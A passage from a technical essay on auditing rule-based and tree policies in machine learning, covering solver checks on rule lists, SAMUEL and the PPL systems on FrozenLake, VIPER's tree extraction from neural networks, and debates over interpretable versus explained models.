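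Reordering needs a similar check. Swapping two neighbouring rules can change an output only if they predict different classes and some input matches both but no earlier rule. If the solver proves no such input exists, the order of those two rules doesn't matter. In two-class lists from GAssist, the order of the regular rules doesn't matter at all. Where order does matter, the auditor can mark the pair so that readers know which earlier rule to remember.

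The solver can also search for inputs that violate a stated requirement. Suppose a court requires that a defendant's sex alone must never change the prediction. The formula then applies two copies of the list to two people who differ only in sex, and requires their predictions to differ. For the reoffending list, the solver could return a 19-year-old with no prior offences, for whom the list predicts "yes" for a man and "no" for a woman. A second requirement might be that more prior offences never change a "yes" to a "no". The solver would find no violation of this requirement, which proves that the list meets it for everyone, including people unlike anyone in the data.

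Finally, the auditor can compute explanations for individual decisions, especially disputed ones. Listing all the abductive explanations is worthwhile where possible, because there may be a simpler one than the first one found. The contrastive explanations show the person affected which changes could have led to another decision, though some, such as a different age, will be impossible.

These checks establish what the list does but not whether its outputs are right, because the formula doesn't contain the true classes. Checking the outputs requires data with known classes, which can also mislead if some labels are wrong or the cases differ from those the list will later classify.

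Requirements also come from people, and a list can meet them as written without serving their purpose. A list that doesn't use sex as an attribute will pass the court's first test, but it may use other attributes that differ between men and women. In the meningitis tree, the solver can confirm that every patient over 5 with a zone of 0 is diagnosed with meningococcal disease, whether or not they have a stiff neck or vomiting. Only someone who knows the disease and how doctors selected the patients in the data can judge whether that makes sense.

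## Evolved rule policies on the FrozenLake task

When rules control a vehicle or a robot, each action changes the situation in which the next rule applies. The same rule can therefore do harm in one model and none in another, even if it overlaps with no other rule in either. An auditor of a diagnosis list can examine each case separately, because one patient's diagnosis doesn't affect which patient comes next.

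Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning for tasks of this kind. An agent observes its current state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state, repeating this until the episode ends. A policy maps states to actions, and the aim is to find one that earns as much reward as possible over whole episodes. Later rewards usually count for less, as in XCS. A rule list is a policy if its conclusions are actions.

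### Evading a missile with SAMUEL

Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, evolved rule sets that steer a simulated plane away from a missile. Their Pittsburgh-style system, SAMUEL, uses rules that have no order. Six sensors report the plane's last turn, the time since it detected the missile, and the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed. The plane can turn at nine rates. An episode scores 1,000 if the plane escapes and 10t if the missile hits it at time t, so failures score between 10 and 200. More than 25 million combinations of sensor readings are possible, but a rule set in the experiments could hold at most 32 rules, so the rules have to be fairly general.

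When several rules match, SAMUEL compares their strengths. After each episode, it updates every rule that supported an action the plane took:

μ ← (1 − c)μ + cr

v ← (1 − c)v + c(μ − r)²

strength = μ − √v

Here r is the episode's payoff, μ is the rule's running average payoff, v estimates the variance of that payoff, and c was 0.01 in the experiments. Strength in Holland's systems depended only on average reward, whereas this formula also penalizes rules whose payoffs vary.

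The correction can be too strong. Suppose the plane escapes in half of the episodes in which rule A acts, and the missile hits it at time 10 in the other half. A's payoffs are 1,000 and 100, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 450, so its strength settles around 100. If the missile always hits the plane at time 15 when rule B acts, B's strength is 150, which makes B the stronger rule even though the plane never escapes when B acts.

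SAMUEL gives each action the strength of the strongest matching rule that proposes it, then picks an action at random with probabilities based on these strengths, so the strongest rule doesn't always act. A rule therefore has no fixed effective coverage, as in Holland's systems with roulette-wheel selection.

SAMUEL's rules can act outside their match coverage. When no rule has all its conditions met, the rules with the most conditions met compete. One sample rule turns the plane by 90 degrees, and one of its conditions is that the missile is between 500 and 1,400 away. The rule can still act when the missile is only 300 away, if no other rule has more conditions met. Adding a rule whose conditions are all met would stop it. In an ordered list, a rule's printed conditions are an upper limit on the cases it decides, because other rules can only take cases away from it, but this limit doesn't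 hold in SAMUEL.

A rule's strength also depends on what happens before and after it acts, because every rule that supported an action in an episode receives the same payoff. A good first turn receives a payoff of only 50 if a later rule steers the plane into the missile at time 5. SAMUEL's crossover is meant to preserve useful sequences by passing on together the rules that fired one after another in a successful episode. Grefenstette and colleagues warn that the offspring may still behave like neither parent, since a rule's chance of firing depends on "the context provided by all the other rules in the plan".

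The starting situations used in training also matter. In one setup, the missile always started 1,000 away, aimed at the plane, at a speed of 700, and only its bearing was random. In another, its distance, heading and speed also varied by up to 20%. Rule sets trained in the first setup did well there, but steadily worse as the test situations became more varied. Those trained in the second did well across a wide range of tests and only slightly worse in the fixed setup. To suggest why, Grefenstette and colleagues describe a plan that waits three steps and then turns hard right, which would fail against a missile with a different initial speed. Its rules could still have high strengths, because every episode that contributed to them started at the same speed.

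### Ordered and unordered rules on ice

Pittsburgh-style systems for reinforcement learning received little further study, possibly because scoring a single rule set can take many episodes. In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) returned to SAMUEL, whose design they considered too complex, and built two simpler systems, PPL-DL and PPL-ST (PPL stands for Pittsburgh Policy Learner). Their earlier attempt at compact policies, *A genetic fuzzy system for interpretable and parsimonious reinforcement learning policies* (2021), used fuzzy rules.

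Bishop and colleagues tested both PPL systems on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent's input is its column and row. On slippery versions of the grid, it sometimes slides at right angles to the direction it chose. They used grids of 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 12 × 12 cells, each with slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A policy's score is its average discounted reward over episodes that start from every frozen cell. The three grids have 11, 53 and 114 such cells, and on slippery ice they ran 30 episodes from each cell.

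PPL-DL evolves decision lists of 7, 21 or 42 rules, depending on the size of the grid. Each condition is a range of columns and a range of rows, so each rule covers a rectangle. There is no default rule, and a policy scores zero if the agent reaches a cell that no rule covers. Episodes start from every frozen cell, so a list has to cover all of them to avoid this. A final rule with a very large rectangle can act as a default, but the search has to find it.

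PPL-ST rules use the same kind of condition but are not ordered. Each rule has a linear formula that predicts the discounted payoff from the column and row, and the rule's strength is this prediction minus an estimated standard deviation. Before scoring a rule set, the system plays ten episodes with it to update these estimates. It credits each rule with the payoff discounted back to the step on which the rule acted, whereas SAMUEL gave every step the same credit. The strongest matching rule then determines the move, without a random draw.

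PPL-ST's unordered rules are still ranked by strength, and the ranking can differ from cell to cell. Suppose two rules cover the same eight columns, numbered 0 to 7. One proposes "right" with a strength of 0.30 + 0.05x in column x, and the other proposes "down" with a strength of 0.65 − 0.05x. The agent moves down in columns 0 to 3 and right in columns 4 to 7. No ordering of these two rules would reproduce that policy, because whichever came first would decide all eight columns. The boundary between columns 3 and 4 appears in neither rule's condition, so a reader needs the strength formulas to find it.

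### Results on twelve grids

The comparison system was XCS with a linear payoff formula in each rule. Each system ran 30 times on each combination of grid and slip probability. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the best possible policy's score. The last two columns show the number of rules that match at least one cell and propose the action the policy takes there.

| Grid | Slip | PPL-DL score | PPL-ST score | XCS score | PPL-ST rules | XCS rules |
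|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 63.8 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.3 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.3 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 90.7 | 6.5 | 108.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 0 | 88.7 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 17.8 | 261.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.1 | 94.1 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 17.4 | 236.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 101.3 | 94.3 | 18.4 | 272.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.5 | 88.6 | 94.3 | 67.2 | 18.4 | 321.0 |
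| 12 × 12 | 0 | 85.4 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 33.1 | 539.8 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 34.5 | 527.3 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.3 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 35.2 | 697.6 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.5 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 34.1 | 790.4 |

PPL-ST was significantly better than XCS in six settings and significantly worse in four, with no significant difference in the other two. Bishop and colleagues had predicted that PPL-ST would consistently beat XCS as the paths grew longer and the ice more slippery, and they rejected that hypothesis based on these results. However, PPL-ST beat XCS on all three grids when the slip probability was 0.5.

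The comparison favours the PPL systems in two ways. First, each PPL system's score is that of the best rule set in its population, chosen using the same noisy episodes that determine the score, while XCS has only one model to test. This may partly explain why PPL-ST exceeds 100% in two settings, which Bishop and colleagues attribute to overfitting the random slips, but it is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the 27 points on the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.5. Second, the PPL systems played far more episodes than XCS, although all the systems had equal numbers of breeding events.

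On the 12 × 12 grid with slippery ice, PPL-ST scored 672 rule sets in each of 250 generations. Each one needed 10 episodes to update the strengths and 30 from each of the 114 cells for the score:

250 × 672 × (10 + 3,420) = 576,240,000 episodes

According to Bishop and colleagues, one run of PPL-ST used several orders of magnitude more episodes than XCS. The strengths account for only about 0.3% of those episodes, so PPL-DL, which uses ordered lists, needs almost as many. PPL-ST still seemed to be improving on these grids when the runs ended.

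PPL-ST equalled PPL-DL in two settings and beat it in the other ten, by 9 to 12 points on the largest grid. The systems differ in more than rule order, so this is weak evidence against ordered rules. PPL-ST learns from experience within each generation as well as by evolution. Its crossover exchanges only whole rules, while PPL-DL's can combine one parent's columns with the other parent's action. PPL-DL also had a higher average score than XCS in five settings, including all three with a slip probability of 0.5, although Bishop and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant.

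### More rules than cells

In all twelve settings, XCS used 10 to 23 times as many rules as PPL-ST to set the best actions. On the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, XCS used an average of 272.2 such rules and PPL-ST used 18.4, and PPL-ST also scored higher. Part of the gap was by design, since PPL-ST was limited to 21 rules on the 8 × 8 grid, while XCS could hold 2,100, counting copies.

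A reader would need more rules than this count includes to understand a decision by XCS. XCS compares all possible moves, so explaining why it chose "left" also requires the rules for the other directions. The complete XCS populations in this setting had 616 distinct rules on average.

But the 8 × 8 grid has only 53 frozen cells, so a map with an arrow in each would show the entire policy with no overlaps to resolve. XCS used about five times as many rules as the map has arrows. PPL-ST used about a third as many rules as there are arrows, but a reader would have to work out which rule is strongest in each cell. FrozenLake is therefore a useful test of generalisation but a weak test of whether people can read the resulting rules. Rules have a clearer advantage when there are too many states to draw, as in SAMUEL's missile task. However, each additional input there adds another interval to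 every rule, as Bishop and colleagues point out about their own rectangles.

They judged readability by the number of rules and how many overlapped in each cell. They didn't count how many of PPL-DL's ordered rules ever fire, test a neural-network policy, or ask anyone to read the rules.

### When one rule leads to another

Rules can depend on each other without overlapping. Suppose an agent starts in the top left cell of a 3 × 3 grid that isn't slippery, with the goal at the bottom right and a hole at the bottom left.

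| Rule | Cells | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top row, left and middle | right |
| 2 | Right column, top and middle | down |
| 3 | Middle row, left | down |
| 4 | Middle column, middle and bottom | right |

No two rules match the same cell, so their order makes no difference. The agent moves right twice and down twice to reach the goal. Rule 3 would send the agent into the hole, but the agent never enters the cell that rule 3 matches.

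If rule 1's move changes from right to down, the agent's first step takes it to rule 3's cell, and its second takes it into the hole. Rule 3 is now harmful, although its condition, its move and its coverage are the same as before. The new rule 1 isn't necessarily at fault either:

| Move in rule 1 | Move in rule 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| right | down | goal in 4 steps |
| right | right | goal in 4 steps |
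| down | right | goal in 4 steps |
| down | down | hole in 2 steps |

Only the combination in the last row fails, and changing either rule would repair it.

To express this more generally, let d(s) be the share of its steps that the agent spends in state s. Rule k then decides this share of all steps:

Σ d(s), summed over the states s in Eₖ

Precedence determines the effective coverage Eₖ, but d depends on the whole policy, including rules that share no state with rule k. Because a policy generates its own cases, an auditor who changes one rule has to run new episodes before measuring how well the others do. This wasn't necessary in the constructed classification example from the first section, where the 1,000 cases stay the same whichever rules the auditor deletes or swaps.

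The solver check for shadowed rules wouldn't flag rule 3, because some state satisfies its condition. To show that the agent never reaches such a state, the check would also need a description of how each move changes the state. Even then, the result would hold only for the starting cell and the slipperiness of the ice that the description assumes. Suppose the agent slides downwards on 5% of its moves to the right. With the original four rules, 5% of episodes enter rule 3's cell and end in the hole. If rule 3 moved right instead, only 0.25% would end in the hole, because the agent would have to slide twice.

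Starting episodes from every frozen cell, as Bishop and colleagues did, exposes rules like this during training. In the 3 × 3 grid without slipping, the original policy fails from one of the seven possible starting cells, so its score would fall even though it always succeeds from the top left. SAMUEL's fixed setup lacked this safeguard. When the inputs are continuous, episodes can't start from every state, so a test has to sample starting states and may miss a harmful rule that covers only a small part of the input space.

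### Unused rules in a recent system

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolve ordered lists for tasks with continuous inputs. Each condition compares one input with a threshold, and each list ends with a default rule. A list's fitness is

average reward per episode − λ × number of conditions

where λ sets the penalty for length. BASIL also archives the best list it has found for each combination of rule count and average threshold, so users can choose between shorter and longer policies.

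In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, one BASIL run reached the maximum score of 500 in five generations. With 200 lists per generation and five episodes per list, that is about 5,000 episodes. This shows that evolving an ordered policy doesn't have to take hundreds of millions of episodes, but it doesn't show that BASIL is a better method than PPL-DL, because CartPole is a different task from FrozenLake.

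Shahnazari and colleagues print their policies in full, so readers can check them. In MountainCar, the agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Rules 3 and 4 of the printed list together match every position of the car, so rule 5 and the default can never fire. Deleting rule 5 would improve the fitness for any positive λ without changing the car's behaviour, so the search evidently ended before it found this simpler list. This may be because BASIL stops early when it finds a nearly optimal policy.

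Rule 3 of the 3 × 3 grid isn't shadowed, and it applies as soon as the agent slips, although it looks just as unused in a record of successful episodes.

In the rule list for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, rule 3 and the default give the same action. Such a rule matters only if a later rule would otherwise match some of its cases and give a different action.

BASIL's default is typically action 0, which Shahnazari and colleagues describe as a conservative or safe choice. But CartPole has no neutral action, only pushes to the left and right. Whether either push is safe depends on how the cart and pole are moving when the default applies. This in turn depends on which states the other rules lead to but do not match.

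## Rule policies compared with neural-network policies

Bishop and colleagues did not test a neural network on FrozenLake, although neural networks are now the usual form of policy in reinforcement learning. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, and in a common design it outputs zero if the sum is negative. The weights together make up the policy, so an auditor can run it on any state but can't tell from the weights what it does in states they haven't run.

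Rule policies should be easier to audit than neural-network policies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much reward the agent loses by using rules, and on whether the auditor is reading the policy that controls the agent or only a copy of it.

### Policies evolved without copying a network

Genetic programming is an evolutionary search over formulas and programs. Hein and colleagues' *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) uses it to find control policies. For MountainCar, they trained networks on 10,000 recorded transitions to predict how the car responds to each action, then used these predictions to simulate and score candidate formulas. The search returns the best formula at each level of complexity, measured by counting the formula's parts and giving harder operations more weight.

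The neural policy for MountainCar had a penalty of 41.0, where lower is better, and a complexity of 1,581 when written as a formula. Evolved formulas with a complexity of at least 5 had a median penalty of 41.8. The shortest formula, with a complexity of 1, sets the force equal to the car's velocity. It still gets the car to the top, but takes longer.

Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, evolve complete rule sets that end with a default rule, much as Pittsburgh-style systems do. Their conditions can compare two inputs with each other and raise an input to a power. For the cart-pole task, one run produced this ordered list:

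| Rule | Action |
|---|---|
| 1. If 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ < 0.87 × pole angle | push left |
| Otherwise | push right |

An auditor can use arithmetic to answer questions about this policy, such as whether the agent can ever push right while the angle is at least 0.05 and the velocity is at most 0.7. In that range, the left side of the condition is at most 0.0377 and the right side is at least 0.0435, so the agent always pushes left.

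The rule may push the cart the wrong way. In the Gym software that Shahrzad and colleagues used, a positive angle means that the pole leans right, and pushing the cart left makes the pole fall faster. They report that such lists keep the pole up indefinitely, so they may have measured the angle the other way or misprinted the rule. The arithmetic is valid in either case, but only someone who knows what the inputs mean would notice the problem.

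The rule list for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly between pipes, plays perfectly but is harder to read. Its first rule has nine conditions. Three of these limit the bird's vertical position to about 1.90, 0.80 and 0.68 times the same pipe measurement, so only the strictest has any effect. Rule 3 gives the same action as the default that follows it, so it has no effect either.

### Evolved rule sets against evolved networks

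Shahrzad and colleagues compared rule sets with neural networks on two medical tasks, not on the games. Each policy makes one recommendation per patient, so these tests don't involve the sequences of actions that made single rules hard to judge on FrozenLake. When several rules match, the coefficients attached to their actions determine which action is chosen.

On the first task, preventing deaths from heart failure, the best rule sets had an average predicted death rate of 10.8% and the best networks 10.7%, a difference well within chance. The model that predicted these deaths had a correlation of only 0.33 with real outcomes, so the result shows that rules and networks can perform about equally well under this model, but is much weaker evidence about how they would compare in real patients.

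One evolved rule set for this task had 47 rules, including the default. Shahrzad and colleagues deleted the rules that never fired on 300 patients, which left 29, and they call the shorter set functionally equivalent. The two sets are equivalent on those patients, but a deleted rule might have fired on another patient. A solver could check whether that is possible.

On the second task, choosing diabetes treatments, the networks did better on both goals, avoiding readmission (p = 0.0012) and sending patients home in good condition (p = 0.0327). Shahrzad and colleagues call the rules' disadvantage small and "barely significant", partly because the confidence intervals overlap. But the first p-value is stronger evidence of a difference than "barely significant" suggests, and overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

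A domain expert also translated one of the diabetes rule sets into plain English. Each input is 1 if a category applies to the patient and 0 otherwise, so anyone can check the translation:

| Printed condition | Expert's version | Patients who satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| sent by court ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis | has a circulatory diagnosis | everyone without that diagnosis |
| aged 80–90 ≥ 2.29 × newborn admission | newborn admission | everyone except newborn admissions |
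| 0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency admission | emergency admission | everyone except Hispanic patients admitted another way |

If the printed conditions are right, the first two translations reverse what the rules require. The third leaves out ethnicity, even though Shahrzad and colleagues use this example to argue that rules make bias visible. They do discuss another condition in the same rule, which excludes Asian patients. A reader can find the bias in the printed rule, but only by substituting zeros and ones.

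### Copying a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that already plays well. VIPER first runs the network and records which action it takes in each state. It trains a tree on these records and lets the tree control the agent. It then labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the data, and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

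Training the tree on states it visits itself is important because one small mistake can take the agent to a state the network never visited. A tree trained only on the network's path has no examples of how to recover.

Hein and colleagues tried copying a neural policy from its own trajectories and found that this worked only on small, simple problems. Part of the reason may be that those trajectories lack some of the states the copy reaches when it acts. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, later found that copying from the network's states alone was clearly less effective than also using the copy's states.

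VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the total reward from s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if the agent takes action a first. The weight is near zero when all actions lead to similar results and large when one wrong move loses the game.

For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree of 769 nodes that matched the neural network's perfect score of 21. Copying the network in the same way, but without VIPER's weights on the training states, required a tree of 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't give the best balance between size and performance.

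### One audit question for both kinds of policy

Bastani and colleagues took five states in Pong where the agent moves the paddle up. For both a tree policy and a neural-network policy, they determined whether the agent could choose a different action in each state if each input changed by no more than a certain amount.

Each leaf of the tree applies to a box of input values. Suppose a leaf with a different action requires a ball height of at most 40 and a paddle position above 60, while the current values are 42 and 59.5. Reaching that box takes a change of 2 in the height and just over 0.5 in the position, so an auditor who allows changes of up to 1 can rule this leaf out. If the same calculation rules out every leaf with a different action, it proves that no allowed change alters the action. In an ordered rule list, earlier rules may already cover part of a rule's box, so the calculation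 has to use only the remaining part, which is the rule's effective coverage.

A network has no list of boxes to go through. Each unit is either active or at zero, and each combination of these states can give a different formula for the output. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Reluplex, a solver for such networks, can still prove the answer but may take much longer.

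| Question | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Can the action change near a given state in Atari Pong? | proof in under 3 seconds per state | proof in 12 to 649 seconds for four states, none within an hour for the fifth |
| Can the agent ever lose a simplified Pong? | proof or counterexample in under 5 seconds | no losses in 50 sampled games |
| Can the agent ever lose Atari Pong? | perfect score in 50 sampled games | perfect score in 50 sampled games |

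The network timed in the first row was trained separately and is not the one VIPER copied. Its answers were also less precise (to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree). The timings date from 2018, so they are a poor guide to the speed of current solvers.

The result in the second row depends on a description of how the ball and paddle move. The FrozenLake checks for unreachable rules had no comparable description of their environment. Bastani and colleagues wrote the simplified game and the tree's decisions as one formula covering up to 40 steps, long enough for the ball to come back up. If the ball always returns safely, the same argument applies again from there, so the agent never loses. They had no such description of Atari Pong, so they could only sample play from the full game.

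A policy that wins 50 games without a loss could still lose up to about 6% of games, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to one game in 10,000 would take about 30,000 games without a loss. In the simplified game, for example, the 31-node tree also had a perfect record in 50 games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball.

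Bastani and colleagues found the branch responsible and added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Repairs like this are much harder in a neural network, where changing one weight can affect the action in many unrelated states.

Proofs about trees also have limits. For cart-pole, a three-node tree earned the maximum reward, and the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. But the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.

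### When the copy and the network disagree

The original network didn't lose from the position where the tree lost, although it may have lost from others that nobody checked. If the network had stayed in control, an auditor of the tree would have reported a fault that the real system didn't have, and the later proof that the repaired tree never loses would not have applied to the network.

*NeuroRule*, which evolves rule sets that imitate a classification network, has the same difficulty. In one of Kodavanti and colleagues' tests on breast-cancer data, the network was right on every test case within the normal range and the rule set on 94.7%, so the rule set contradicted the network on 5.3% of these cases. On cases with extreme values, the rule set was more accurate than the network (90.9% against 75.9%), but it was a poor explanation of the network there, since the two must have disagreed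 on at least 15% of the cases.

The copies can be very short. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded brevity, the average number of conditions in this test fell from 38.6 to 1.5, with the same 94.7% accuracy on the normal cases. A hospital could reasonably use such a rule set in place of the network. If it kept the network and staff used the short rules to explain its decisions, the rules would sometimes give a different decision from the network's.

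### Benchmarks and programs since 2025

Kohler and colleagues copied networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 smaller policies. These were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose branches test weighted sums of inputs, and small networks. To compare them, they wrote each policy in plain Python and measured the program's size and how long it takes to choose an action. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

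Trees ran faster than networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but networks could be smaller because a tree's full text includes every path. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did on Pong. None of the copies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs.

These measures are consistent and take little computation, but nobody read the policies to assess them. A computer can evaluate a condition such as "0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency admission" almost instantly, but that doesn't show whether a person can understand it.

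They also timed a solver on random questions about whether a policy can take certain actions in a certain region. For LunarLander, a useful question of this kind is whether the lander can ever push towards the ground when it is already close. Proof time rose steeply with network size. They didn't time trees, which need different software, so the results don't show how much time a tree would save. They note that choosing questions that cover every risk is an open problem.

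In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied neural networks for ten tasks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows four of their results, with standard deviations. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running and walking robots.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
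| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees stayed close to the networks on most of the simpler tasks but lost about half of the reward on the two robot tasks. On LunarLander, the tree beat the network it copied, which is further evidence that a copy can behave quite differently from the original. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues kept 96% of a network's reward on the half-cheetah task, but their tree had 9,757 nodes and the network was much weaker, with a reward of 4,189. A larger tree might therefore recover some of the loss, but it would be harder to read.

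Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing rarely visited branches. They tested the reward after each cut and undid cuts that lowered it too much. On a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the average reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 163.5 with 126, then rose to 206.4 with 32. The reward varied widely between episodes, so small differences in this sequence mean little. The reward test is necessary because a rarely visited branch can be crucial, like the unused rule in the 3 × 3 grid that applies only after a slip. But if the test episodes seldom reach that branch, the test can also miss the damage from removing it.

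Other recent methods reduce a policy to a formula. *ReShap* (2026) prints linear formulas that an earlier method, SILVER, extracted from three cart-pole networks. Each is a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, but the weights differ. If the cart is one unit right of centre and the pole leans left by 0.2 and rotates left at 0.2, two of the formulas give results of opposite sign, which would mean pushing the cart in opposite directions. An auditor who has approved one formula can't assume that another network trained on the same task would act the same way.

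Researchers also use large language models to write policies as code. An early example is Code as Policies, a 2023 method that generates Python programs to control robots (described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025). *PolicyEvolve* (2025) evolves rule-based programs for multiplayer games, and *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) apply similar searches to control tasks. *PolicyEvolve* claims that the logic and readability of code ensure that a policy is safe. The simplified Pong tree is a counterexample, since its 31 nodes were readable and it could still lose. Readability makes faults easier to find and repair when someone checks the code.

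*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns short programs for scheduling, limited to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. It also uses a language model to explain the finished program in words. As the diabetes translation shows, a fluent explanation can reverse a condition, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot detect the error.

None of these studies compares a neural policy with XCS, SAMUEL or the PPL systems on the same control task. EVOTER comes closest, because it evolves and scores complete rule sets, but its comparisons with networks involve single medical recommendations. On CartPole, BASIL's best list and Ringer and Tokic's network both reached the maximum of 500, so results from these separate studies can't show which performs better. A useful comparison would need a harder task, with the same number of training episodes and the same audit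 questions for both policies.

### Interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind falling rule lists, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. The disagreements between networks and their copies support her argument. An explanation that is wrong on 5% of cases is a serious problem if one of those cases is a disputed diagnosis, and a rule list used to make the decisions can't misrepresent them in this way.

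In a 2022 paper with Mansour and Moshkovitz, Rudin argued that the usual objection to interpretable models, that they perform worse, doesn't apply to mazes with continuous positions, because a small tree that tests weighted sums can always solve them optimally. Kohler and colleagues reply that this doesn't show that people can interpret such a tree. They also cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree.

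*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar criticism of VIPER. A computer can always list the conditions that led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a solver could check, and 769 nodes are few enough for that. A policy can therefore be easy for a solver to verify but hard for a person to read, so "interpretable" is too vague a requirement unless we specify who or what will check the policy.

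On tasks with a few meaningful inputs, such as cart-pole and MountainCar, following Rudin's advice sacrifices little performance, and there seems to be no good reason to deploy a network and audit a copy. The case for her advice is weaker for the walking robots, where the trees lost half of the reward, and for Seaquest, where no small policy worked. For such tasks, someone has to decide whether the extra performance justifies a policy that is harder to check, or whether to automate the task at all.

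Images and language are even harder for rule policies, and Shahrzad and colleagues themselves accept that deep learning is often the better choice for text, sound and video. Bastani and colleagues gave VIPER's Pong tree a few numbers they had extracted beforehand, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, instead of the screen image. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent methods often assume that a neural network will do this extraction. If the network mistakes part of the background for the ball, the tree will choose the right action for the wrong position, and no proof about the tree will reveal the error.
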